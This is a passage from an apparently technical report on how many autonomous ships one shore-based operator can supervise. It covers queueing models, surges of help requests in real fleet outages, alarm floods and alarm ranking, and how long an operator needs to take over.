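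The count also omits engine faults, lost data links, difficult berthings, and manoeuvres that need approval but never come within 185 metres of a collision.

Other features of the data could make the figure too high. Tugs and pilot boats come close to large ships on purpose, especially near a port, and Hwang and colleagues don't mention removing them. The tracks also come from crewed ships, and good automation might keep a greater distance or deal with a close encounter without calling anybody. The 3.93% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a ship off Busan would call for help. The comparison between waters is probably more trustworthy, and it suggests that ships need help about 13 times as often off Busan as along the open coast.

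The assumption that ships need help independently of one another is doubtful even in ordinary traffic. If two ships in the fleet get too close to each other, both need help at once. Traffic also has busy hours. If the ships off Busan needed help 7.86% of the time during half of the day and never during the other half, the average would still be 3.93%, but with ten ships, calls would overlap 9.1% of the time instead of 5.6%. The researchers could have tested the assumption directly, because their tracks show how often two real ships were in close encounters during the same minute.

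### How long does a ship wait in the queue?

The overlap formula gives the chance that two ships need help at the same time, but not how long the second one waits. To calculate the wait, we need a queueing model. As in the fan-out calculation, each ship runs alone for an average of 25 minutes and then needs the operator for an average of five. Here, both durations vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, and the operator helps the ships in the order they call.

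If *r* is the interaction time divided by the neglect time (here 0.2), the calculation starts from S₀ = 1 and adds one ship at a time:

S_N = 1 + *N* × *r* × S_(N−1)

The operator is busy for a share *B* = 1 − 1/S_N of her time. On average, she completes *B*/IT interactions a minute, so each of the *N* ships gets one every *N* × IT/*B* minutes. The average wait is this interval minus the neglect time and the interaction time. For four ships, S₄ is 2.51, *B* is 60%, and the wait is 33.2 − 25 − 5 = 3.2 minutes.

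| Ships | Operator busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls | Calls that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | 0 min | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 0.8 min | 6% |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 1.9 min | 14% |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 3.2 min | 23% |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 7.1 min | 46% |

Fan-out allowed six of these ships, and the 70% limit on utilisation allowed four. But with four ships, nearly a quarter of calls wait more than five minutes. A ship's response deadline is the longest its automation can safely wait for an answer. A five-minute wait may be fine for a warm bearing in mid-ocean, but it is too long if the deadline is two minutes. A centre should therefore compare the waits with the deadlines and not rely on utilisation alone.

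The operator could shorten the dangerous waits by taking urgent calls first, but ships with less urgent calls would then wait longer. The model also assumes that she notices every call immediately, and the drone experiments described earlier give good reason to doubt this.

Backlogs clear slowly because ordinary calls keep coming. If a centre's operators are normally busy 70% of the time, they have only 30% of their time for a backlog. A surge that would take all of them an hour to handle with no other work would therefore take 200 minutes to clear.

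### One cause can make the whole fleet call

The independence formula is plainly wrong as a forecast because some events affect every ship in an area. Fog can put a whole fleet outside its operational envelope within minutes. Interference with satellite navigation can leave every ship without a reliable position, and a faulty software update can give sister ships the same problem at the same time. Under the formula, all ten ships off Busan would need help together for about one minute in 200 million years. If a shared event makes them all need help for just one hour a year, a ten-ship surge is roughly 13 billion times as likely as the formula suggests.

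The US Navy has already had several uncrewed vessels need help at once. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a test off California in August 2025, when a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed vessels drifting for almost an hour. In April 2025, the network had struggled to carry the data needed to control several vehicles at once. The Navy concluded in a safety report that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load".

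Extra operators would not have helped during the August outage, since nobody could reach the boats. They would help once the link returned and somebody had to check all 24. If each check took 225 seconds, like the full switch between ships described earlier, four operators would need more than 22 minutes to check them all.

On 31 March 2026, a fault inside a fleet of driverless taxis stopped cars on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. The cars were run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu. In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer says at least 100 cars stopped. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that nobody was injured. But City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who spent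 nearly two hours in a car that had stopped in the middle of a ring road. His calls to the number on the car's screen kept getting cut off. So the passengers lost their usual way of getting help when many of them needed it, though it isn't clear whether the calls failed because of the original fault or because too many people were calling.

Staffing for surges is expensive because the number of operators needed grows in proportion to the number of ships that call at once. Suppose 30 ships call together, each needs five minutes of help, and none can wait more than five minutes for it to start. Each operator can help one ship immediately and a second after five minutes, so the centre needs 15 operators. With 60 ships it needs 30. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, reach the same conclusion for remote support of driverless cars when requests arrive in batches. In their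 model, however, a batch comes from a single car, which sends several possible versions of the next few moments to different people at once. Even so, they find remote support much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

In this example, an owner who staffed for the worst surge would have about two ships per operator, and most of the operators would have little to do on an ordinary day.

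### Waymo's stopped cars in San Francisco

The best-documented surge in requests for help from a commercial fleet happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

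In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

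The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during those 11 hours. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total overstates the effect of the slow answers, because Waymo's count includes stops for traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour. Still, a two-minute stop can matter a great deal in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

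The cars probably didn't badly need most of the help they requested. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, and they had worked in smaller outages. A cautious rule that takes an agent a few seconds on a normal day can overwhelm agents when hundreds of cars apply it on the same evening. Remote operation centres could easily make this mistake, since asking a human when in doubt looks like the safe choice when each ship is considered separately.

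The surge also affected emergency dispatchers who needed help from Waymo's agents. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, which is consistent with a backlog that cleared slowly.

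If a ship stopped in a fairway, the coastguard, the port and nearby vessels would all call the operator who is trying to move it. Research on naval frigates suggests that people find it hard to combine such communication with their main task, according to *JIP Autonomous Shipping* (van den Broek, 2019), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO.

The same power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, but a shore centre should plan for an event that multiplies requests while weakening its connection to the ships.

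It isn't clear how many agents were on duty that evening. At a hearing in March 2026, company representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in mid-February for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio is no guide for ships, because the agents answer short questions while the car does the driving, and not all of the cars are on the road at once. But it does show how few agents there can be for each car in a surge. If each of the 829 cars had sent one question at the same time, even 70 agents covering no other city would have had about 12 questions each.

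Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of questions its cars ask. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations, and staff get an early alert when requests rise suddenly. It has also started ranking problems by urgency. These changes seem sensible, but nobody outside the company can yet judge how well they would work in a larger outage.

### One person with up to four requests

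*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one operator receives several requests at once. In theேstudy, 23 people guided simulated driverless cars through motorway road works that the cars could not or were not allowed to handle alone. Between one and four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get all of them through.

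Each participant tried three ways of guiding the cars. They could choose one of the paths the car suggested, click a series of points for it to follow, or draw its path with the mouse.

| Requests at once | Average workload (NASA-TLX, out of 20) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 9.5 |

The largest increase came with the second request, much as Arholm found the largest increase between one ship and several. As the number of requests rose, participants also left more of them unfinished, and cars stood still without attention for longer.

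The method of control mattered almost as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.1 when people chose a suggested path, 8.0 when they clicked points and 9.7 when they drew lines. With four requests, drawing led to far more unfinished requests than the other methods. One likely reason is that drawing took more inputs. At the standard zoom, a car needed at least three choices of path, seven sets of points or ten drawn lines, so four cars needed at least 12 inputs when people chose paths and 40 when they drew.

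This result supports giving operators in a remote operation centre proposals to choose from, at least when several ships need help at once. The experiment doesn't show that one person can handle four ships in trouble. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions. A neglected car stopped, but a ship can't stop as quickly. All four cars also had the same problem, whereas an operator might have one ship with a failed thruster, another near a fishing fleet and a third with an overheating engine, and would have to understand each situation separately. The participants were also young adults with no experience of remote control, so trained operators might do better.

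### Reserve operators

The simplest remedy is a reserve operator. If ten ships off Busan need help independently of one another, a single operator has more than one ship in difficulty 5.6% of the time. With one reserve operator, a ship goes without help only 0.6% of the time, and with two, 0.04%. The first reserve operator therefore provides most of the benefit, and several operators can share one.

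These figures assume that the reserve operator can start at once, which is optimistic for someone who hasn't been following the ships, like the backup at the Nordic ferry centre described earlier. If all ten ships need help at once and each takes five minutes, adding one reserve operator cuts the longest wait from 45 minutes to 20, which is still long.

### Passing ships to another crew

A centre can call on a second remote crew, as in the SEAMLESS project that Krogness describes. This gives it more help than a single reserve operator would, without paying people to stand by. However, the second crew has its own ships, and if these are in the same fog or depend on the same satellite network, that crew will be busy too. Pairing crews whose ships sail in different waters and use different data links would make sense, but those crews may not know each other's routes.

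It also matters which ships the operator hands over. In van den Broek's concept, the operator keeps the ship in difficulty and passes the quiet ones to a colleague in the same centre or another one, so nobody new has to work out what is happening on the troubled ship during the emergency. This works well for one troubled ship, but if two are in trouble, at least one of them has to go to somebody new. The handover also takes up the first operator's time when she can least spare it.

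### Sharing all the ships among all the operators

A centre can also stop assigning each ship to a fixed operator and let whoever is free take the next call. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), also from TNO, proposes an algorithm that distributes tasks among operators according to their mental load, and a continuous risk assessment that alerts an operator when she needs to rebuild her awareness of a ship. The concept assumes that the ships no longer need permanent supervision.

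The queue shows what sharing could achieve. Two operators with four ships each have the waits given above. If they share all eight, with the same 25 and five minutes:

| Arrangement | Average wait | Calls that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two operators, four ships each | 3.2 min | 23% |
| Two operators sharing eight ships | 1.6 min | 12% |

Sharing halves the wait because one operator no longer sits idle while two ships queue for the other. But the operators know each ship less well. If this adds a minute and a half to every interaction, the average wait is back at 3.2 minutes and each interaction also takes longer, so the centre would have been better off with fixed assignments. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on how much time switching between ships adds, which nobody has measured properly. Sharing also doesn't create spare capacity if all eight ships call at once.

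### Staggering the departures

Hwang and colleagues' ten ships reach Busan together, which is the worst possible timetable for overlapping calls. If arrivals were staggered so that only two ships were in the approach at a time while the other eight were in open coastal water, calls would overlap 0.36% of the time instead of 5.6%. The approach period would last five times as long, so the total time with overlapping calls would fall by about two thirds.

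Owners can't always choose departure times, though, because many depend on tides, berths and customers. A delay in one port can also bring ships together again. Staggering departures helps with local hazards, such as a crowded port approach, but not with a satellite outage that affects ships along the whole route.

### Automation that buys time

The remaining option is to let the ships wait longer. In the queue with one operator and four ships, 23% of calls wait more than five minutes but only 5% wait more than 15. Automation that could keep every ship safe for an extra ten minutes would therefore prevent most missed deadlines without extra staff.

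*Foundation models on the bridge* describes one way to gain some of that time. When software detects something unusual, a model that interprets camera images chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths over clear water, or tells the vessel to hold its position. The operator can override it at any moment. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds understood the situation nearly as well as slower ones. In scenes with a fire, the chosen manoeuvres took the vessel farther from it. This is promising for hazards such as a diver's flag, which ordinary collision avoidance may not recognise. However, a short manoeuvre covers only the gap before an operator takes over, and the trial involved one vessel, so it didn't show how long a fleet could wait.

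Van den Broek's simpler last resort is for the ship to slow down and hold its position with its thrusters or an anchor. This can work for a single ship with sea room. In a narrow channel, a stationary ship may block others, as the taxis did, and a ship that has lost its engine in deep water can neither hold its position nor anchor. If twenty ships stop in the same strait, they become a hazard to one another and to everyone else. A shared fault may stop the whole fleet at once, so a centre needs to check that there is room for every ship to stop.

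## How should alarms from many ships be ranked and grouped?

When several ships raise alarms at once, the operator has to decide which to answer first, and the urgent alarms may be hard to find among hundreds of minor ones. Software can help by grouping alarms that share a cause and by ranking first the ship that will come to harm soonest if the operator doesn't act, but either step can also hide the most important alarm.

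### One fault can set off a thousand alarms

Alarm systems usually monitor each piece of equipment separately. If a generator stops, the pumps it powers stop too, the cooling water loses pressure and temperatures rise. Each of these changes sets off its own alarm, so the operator sees dozens of alarms from one fault.

In an extreme example, the engine control room of the cruise ship Viking Sky had up to 1,000 alarms in the first ten seconds of a blackout, many of them not critical, according to Linington. The engineers needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running again, according to the official Norwegian investigation, NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024). This was partly because the crew had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator, but NSIA also found faults in the alarm system's design that had probably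 made the engineers less effective.

Ferry engineers told Man and Persson about similar problems. On one hybrid ferry, a blackout could produce hundreds of alarms at once. On another, the engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because of failed battery sensors. They also had to deal with alarms on several panels. A remote operation centre adds more displays, and participants worried that operators at workstations like the one with up to 13 screens would struggle if several ships had problems at the same time.

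Fewer alarms are not always better, though. Ship engineers told Man and Persson that they often hear or smell a fault before it sets off an alarm. An operator ashore can't, so she depends more on alarms. Crews also described automation that changed mode during a critical approach without raising an alarm.

### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, and their limits on alarm rates are the usual starting point. The best known come from EEMUA 191, an engineering association's guide now in its fourth edition (EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024)), and ISA-18.2, an American standard. According to ABB, EEMUA's guide recommends an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes during steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator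 can deal with them. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can manage a long-term average of at most 12 alarms an hour, or two in ten minutes. It attributes such targets largely to the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards, so they are sensible conventions rather than measured limits of human ability. They may be too high for a remote operator, who often has to switch to another ship to understand an alarm.

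These limits apply to each operator, so all the ships an operator supervises share them. A ship that gives one alarm every 20 minutes is quiet, but six such ships give 18 alarms an hour, 50% more than the highest manageable average of 12. If every alarm required a full switch between ships, at the 225 seconds estimated earlier, the three alarms in an average ten minutes would take more than 11 minutes to deal with, and the operator would keep falling further behind. To keep six ships within 12 alarms an hour, each can average only one every half hour.

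If these 18 alarms an hour came independently of one another, more than ten would arrive in only about one ten-minute period in 3,400, so chance alone would seldom cause a flood. Floods come mostly from faults that set off many alarms, and each extra ship brings its own faults. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives a typical target of less than 1% of the time in flood and calls for action above 5%. If each of six ships is in flood 1% of the time, at unrelated times, the operator has at least one ship in flood 5.9% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold even though each ship alone is well below it.

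Real ships produce many more alarms than the ones in this example. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. Fewer than half of the ships stayed below 30 alarms an hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, and the worst peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes. Six ships with 30 alarms an hour each would send their operator 30 every ten minutes, a permanent alarm flood. Smith reports in *Lloyd's Register report suggests alarms could be contributing to serious incidents* that, according to an earlier Lloyd's Register study, hourly bridge alarms had almost tripled in two decades even in the open ocean. A centre that forwarded today's alarms to shore unfiltered would overload its operators before anything serious went wrong.

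### Four priorities for one ship

IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) divides alerts into four priorities. The examples here are invented.

| Priority | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life or to the ship; act at once | Fire in the engine room |
| Alarm | Needs attention and action now to prevent a hazard | Another vessel on a collision course |
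| Warning | Needs attention now, but not yet action | A bearing getting hotter |
| Caution | Out of the ordinary and worth knowing about | One of two position receivers switched off |

By default, the display lists alerts by priority and, within each priority, in the order they occurred. This works reasonably well on a bridge, where the crew already knows the ship's situation. With several ships, the order of occurrence is a poor guide to urgency. One ship's alarm for a collision two minutes away may appear below another ship's earlier alarm for a collision ten minutes away.

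An alarm's priority can also mislead. A hot bearing is ranked as a warning whether the ship is in mid-ocean or just upwind of a shoal, because the machinery system measures temperature and has no information about the shoal. The officer of the watch on board connects the alarm with the shoal, but a remote operator with six ships may not remember which one is near it.

IMO's escalation rule causes another problem. It requires an unanswered warning to sound again or become an alarm within five minutes, which makes sense when a bridge team has overlooked it. But if a remote operator spends six minutes docking one ship, unanswered warnings from the other five could all become alarms, even if those ships are in no more danger than before.

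IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships bases alerts for remote operation centres on the same bridge standards. It calls for a way to judge the urgency of competing alerts and organise them by ship, but it doesn't set an order of priority between ships. It usefully adds that an abnormal condition affecting more than one ship should count as an alarm.

The bridge standards may also be a poor model for machinery. IMarEST (2026), a professional body for marine engineers, told IMO in January that the standards were designed for a permanently staffed bridge, whereas engine alarms reflect knock-on effects between machines. IMPA (2026), the maritime pilots' association, reports that the IMO sub-committee working on a new engine-room standard rejected the bridge approach and concluded that a better one was needed. Remote operators who supervise both navigation and machinery will also need that better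 approach.

### Ranking three calls from three ships

Ranking alarms from different ships requires knowing how serious the consequences would be if nobody answered, how much time is left, and whether the automation can cope alone. In the following invented case, three calls arrive within a few seconds, the container ship's first and the bulk carrier's last.

| Ship | Problem | IMO priority | Response deadline | Work needed | If nobody answers |
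|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship | Fishing boat crossing ahead | Alarm | 4 min | 3 min | The automation makes a lawful turn |
| Ferry with 80 passengers | Docking sensor has failed | Alarm | 10 min | 4 min | The ferry can no longer hold its position off the quay |
| Bulk carrier | Hot bearing, upwind of a shoal | Warning | 5 min | 3 min | The engine shuts down and the ship drifts towards the shoal |

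The three calls need ten minutes of work in total. The operator can't finish both the container ship's call and the bulk carrier's before their deadlines, so the order she works in determines which deadline she misses.

| Ranking | Order of work | What happens to the bulk carrier |
|---|---|---|
| IMO priority, then arrival | Container ship, ferry, bulk carrier | She starts on it at minute 7, after the engine has stopped |
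| Consequences only | Ferry, bulk carrier, container ship | She finishes at minute 7, two minutes late |
| Time left only | Container ship, bulk carrier, ferry | She finishes at minute 6, one minute late |
| All three criteria | Bulk carrier, ferry, container ship | She finishes at minute 3, in time |

In the last row, she finishes with the ferry at minute 7, well before its deadline. The container ship turns at minute 4 without a human check, and she reviews the result afterwards. Each of the other rankings leaves out something important; ranking by time left, for example, sends her first to the ship that needs her least.

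The weak point is the assumption that the container ship's automation can cope. If its radar picture were doubtful, the operator would have to check the turn, and she couldn't meet both that deadline and the bulk carrier's in any order. She would know from the same calculation, as soon as the calls arrived, that she needed a colleague. This early warning may be the most valuable thing a ranking can provide, because a colleague who starts at minute zero can still save the bulk carrier.

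Software would have to estimate all of these times, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong. It should show the reason for each ship's place in the ranking, such as "engine stops in 5 min, shoal downwind", so that the operator can correct the order. Because interrupting work has its own risks, the software should not move the operator to another ship partway through an action unless the new danger is clearly worse.

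### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. Suppose a ship is in real danger during one in every 1,000 ten-minute periods, or about once a week. The detector catches 99% of the dangers and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the safe periods. In 100,000 periods:

| | Periods | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 100 | 99 |
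| No danger | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. To make half of them real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% without missing more dangers. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more dangers.

Adding ships doesn't change this percentage, but it increases the number of false alarms one person sees. With six of these ships, the operator gets between nine and ten alarms a day, and all but about one are false. Checking the false ones at 225 seconds each takes just over half an hour a day across all shifts. So false alarms from a good detector take up little time. The bigger danger is that operators come to expect them and respond to a real alarm slowly or not at all.

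The Lloyd's Register research found that crews already silence alarms without acknowledging them and even physically bypass alarm circuits, as Professional Mariner reports. Man and Persson found that shortcomings in alarm systems were one reason navigators doubted that remote operation would work. An operator's distrust of one ship's alarms might also spread to other ships supervised from the same desk. An operator who has learned to ignore one ferry's faulty battery sensors could easily dismiss a real battery alarm from its sister ship.

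On the ferry where nearly half of the alarms were false, the cause was broken sensors, which the owner can repair. Repairs would not remove the false alarms in the calculation above, which occur because the danger is rare.

### Grouping alarms by cause

The most promising way to handle a flood of alarms is to replace it with one message about the cause. A blackout would appear as "all generators stopped", with the alarms for its expected consequences hidden beneath that message. Some process plants also mark the first alarm in a series, since it often indicates the cause. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management* lists both techniques.

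IMO allows designers to group bridge alerts of the same kind and priority, but restricts this because opening a group takes the operator extra steps. Each new alert makes the group sound again, and the operator normally has to acknowledge alarms and warnings one by one. These rules make it harder for a group to hide something important, but they would work badly in a blackout like Viking Sky's. If half of the 1,000 alerts needed acknowledgement and each took two seconds, acknowledging them would take nearly 17 minutes.

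It would be better to sound the group again only for alarms that the blackout doesn't explain. A stopped cooling pump is an expected consequence, but smoke in the engine room is not, so the smoke alarm should stay outside the group. Designers have to list each fault's consequences in advance, and a mistake in the list could hide a second fault that looks like a result of the first.

Grouping can also work across ships. If six ships lose the same satellite link, one message naming all six is more useful than six separate alarms. The operator still needs to see the ships ranked by urgency beneath that message, because losing the link is far more urgent for a ship in a narrow channel than for one in mid-ocean.

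### Suppressing alarms that seem unimportant

Suppression removes alarms instead of combining them. Software can hide alarms from equipment that is out of service, or drop a "high" alarm once the "very high" one has sounded. It can also wait a few seconds and ignore any alarm that clears in that time. Lloyd's Register concludes that modest engineering changes can meaningfully improve ships' alarm systems, which suggests that many of today's nuisance alarms are avoidable.

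A reasonable filter for brief alarms might have hidden all 18 of Viking Sky's low-oil alarms on the morning of the accident, although low oil was the real problem. Leaving every alarm in place didn't help either. gCaptain reports that the control room registered around 200 alarms before the power failed, including 90 tank-level warnings. A counter showing in a single message that low-oil alarms had come back 18 times in four hours would have been more useful than either approach.

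An operator may also silence an alarm herself temporarily, for example while a technician repairs a sensor. With several ships, she could easily forget which alarms she has silenced on which ship, and the operator who takes over from her may never have known about them. A list of each ship's silenced alarms, with a time when each silencing ends, would reduce this risk.

### Showing how likely an alarm is to be true

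A likelihood display grades alarms by how likely the danger is. Suppose a camera check in the earlier example confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones.

| Grade | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable (camera confirms) | 89 | 50 | 64% |
| Possible (camera does not confirm) | 10 | 949 | 1% |

The upper grade is now worth an immediate response. But the lower grade still contains one in ten of the detected dangers, and an operator who finds that 99% of these alarms are false will soon stop looking at them. The display should therefore rank alarms by possible harm as well as probability, so that a 1% chance of hitting a passenger ferry gets attention before a 1% chance of a blocked filter. The practical benefit depends on how operators respond to the grades, which can't be predicted from the arithmetic.

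### Letting AI rank the alarms

AI could take over estimating consequences, deadlines and the automation's chances of success from a ship's position, weather and machinery data. It might detect combinations that no designer listed, such as a slightly hot bearing on a ship with a shoal to leeward. Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the display to the operator's state, so that an overloaded operator would get less explanation. Their framework is based on a literature review, so it doesn't show that such a display would improve the operator's choices.

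A model trained to rank alarms using logs of how operators responded to past ones can reproduce the operators' mistakes. Viking Sky's crew, for example, acknowledged the low-oil alarms and sailed on, and a model trained on such responses would treat these alarms as harmless. Serious accidents are too rare to correct this error, so the model could look accurate for years while ranking the most dangerous alarms last.

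It is safest to let AI reorder alarms but not delete any, and to keep emergency alarms at the top by a fixed rule. IMO already requires a bridge display to show when there are more alerts than fit on the screen, and to let the operator bring up the rest with a single action. Applying that rule to a fleet display would limit the damage from a bad ranking, but only if the operator has time to look at the remaining alerts.

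### From the alarm to taking over

Once the operator has chosen a ship, she has to understand its problem quickly. In Porathe's example for his quickly-getting-into-the-loop display, a vessel that should give way approaches on the port bow. An orange border marks the call as a warning that needs no manual action. An icon shows the other vessel as it would look from the bridge, and other symbols show the weather and visibility. The display also shows which collision rule applies and the automation's planned action, with a shrinking red pie chart for the time left before the automation acts.

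The screen therefore covers two of the three ranking criteria, the time left and the automation's plan. It deals with only one ship, so it can't show how that ship's call compares with the others. If two ships call at the same time, their calls must be ranked to determine which ship's screen opens first.

Porathe also wants operators to be able to postpone an automatic action, and uses Viking Sky as his example. The protection system shut down the generators without giving the crew a choice, although sheltered water was only half an hour away. He proposes a "defer engine shutdown" button beside the oil pressure and temperature readings. About eight minutes passed between the first oil-pressure alarm that afternoon and the first shutdown, so a remote operator could have used such a button in time unless another ship kept them busy throughout. Deferring the shutdown might not have helped anyway,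 since NSIA later found too little oil in every running generator, and engines without oil can soon fail by themselves.

His firmest rule is that the automation must never hand a ship to an unprepared operator. It keeps control until she takes over, for instance by pressing a button on a joystick. This protects the ship when she responds late, if the automation has something safe to do in the meantime. A joystick shared by several ships would also need to show clearly which one it controls, because participants at MARIN took control of the wrong ship.

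## How can the number of ships per operator change during a voyage?

A remote operation centre can give one operator several ships in open water and take most of them away before one reaches port. A fixed number of ships per operator would either be too high near port or leave operators with little to do at sea. Between Jeju and Busan, for example, ships needed help about 13 times as often off Busan as along the open coast.

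Suppose one operator can safely supervise six ships in open water, three along the coast and one in a port approach. An invented 30-hour voyage would then need this much of an operator's time:

| Part of the voyage | Hours | Ships per operator | Operator-hours for this ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Coastal traffic | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Port approaches | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Whole voyage | 30 | 3.5 on average | 8.7 |

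Keeping a fixed ratio of one ship per operator would take 30 operator-hours. The port approaches make up a tenth of the voyage but more than a third of the operator's work, so the saving depends heavily on how much of the voyage is in open water. Without the 20 hours of open water, the average falls to 1.9 ships per operator. A ferry on a 20-minute crossing has almost no quiet phase, so its owner would gain very little from a variable ratio.

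### Automation that gives enough notice

To vary the ratio safely, the centre has to know how long each ship can wait for an operator's response. Rødseth proposed constrained autonomy as a way to guarantee this in a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Designers restrict the automation to situations in which it can detect that it is approaching its limits and alert the operator early enough. If the operator doesn't respond in time, the ship enters a fallback state by itself.

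Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, express the condition as

T_DL > T_MR

where T_DL is the response deadline and T_MR is the operator's maximum response time, the longest she needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely. As long as the condition holds, she is free to do other things. They give the example of an autopilot in waters with obstacles. On its own, it needs somebody to watch it all the time. The same autopilot connected to a radar that warns the operator early enough can steer unwatched until the warning comes.

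If the automation can handle the ship for now but can't predict for how long, the operator has to keep watching. Better automation therefore doesn't allow more ships per operator unless the operator also knows how long it can handle the ship.

That deadline changes along the route. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that 20 minutes may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar, which would be long enough to wake a sleeping crew. The times are much shorter in port. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, list the response time and the deadline with wind, current and visibility as limits on what the ship may do. In their example for normal operation, the response time is under 20 seconds and the deadline is under 30. An operator with ten seconds to spare can't finish dealing with another ship first. The numbers only illustrate the method, and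 the limit on the deadline should be a minimum, not a maximum.

Long deadlines are hard to guarantee even at sea, because the automation has to detect the problem early enough. Two ships closing at 30 knots cover 15 nautical miles in half an hour, and radar can often detect a large ship at that distance. But if it detects a small boat only 4 nautical miles away and the two are closing at 20 knots, they meet in 12 minutes. This matters only when the automation can't avoid the boat without the operator's help.

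Rødseth acknowledged in 2018 that it wasn't clear how easily designers could identify the necessary limits. He expected constrained autonomy to reduce the problems of operators who are out of the loop, but noted that he and his team hadn't studied this. *Learning to Swim* describes a related project, B ZERO, which aims for eight hours without a watch on the bridge of a crewed ship. Success would be good evidence that the automation can give enough notice. It wouldn't show that one operator can supervise several ships, because the crew members called by the automation have only their own ship to look after.

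### How long does an operator need to take over?

In Rødseth and Wennersberg's opinion, an operator ashore would very likely need less than a minute to take over safely after an alert. They base this partly on driving experiments in which about seven seconds seemed to be enough, but they note that people build up situation awareness differently on ships.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed captains, who regularly take over ships at short notice. A captain called to the bridge by the officer of the watch has to find out what is happening and decide what to do, much like an operator answering a call from the automation. Of the 47 master mariners surveyed online, 38 had answered emergency calls. The researchers asked how long it took to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and for particular emergencies also how much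 time had been available.

| Type of call | Average time needed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | Not asked |
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 min | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

Some captains gave times much longer than the averages, up to ten minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. More experienced captains didn't give shorter times.

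These figures could be too high for a remote operator, because she is already at her desk and doesn't have to walk to the bridge. They could also be too low, because captains can look out of the window and the officer who called them can explain the problem. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and these may be all a remote operator has. The captains also gave these times from memory, sometimes probably years later, and nobody had measured them.

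The time available is also an uncertain guide to deadlines. An officer may call the captain late out of reluctance to disturb him, while automation can call as soon as a set condition occurs. But an experienced officer may see trouble coming before the automation would.

### A worst-case rule

Rødseth's condition covers one ship at a time. When an operator supervises several, her response time for one ship includes the time she spends on the others. In the worst case, all the ships need her attention at once.

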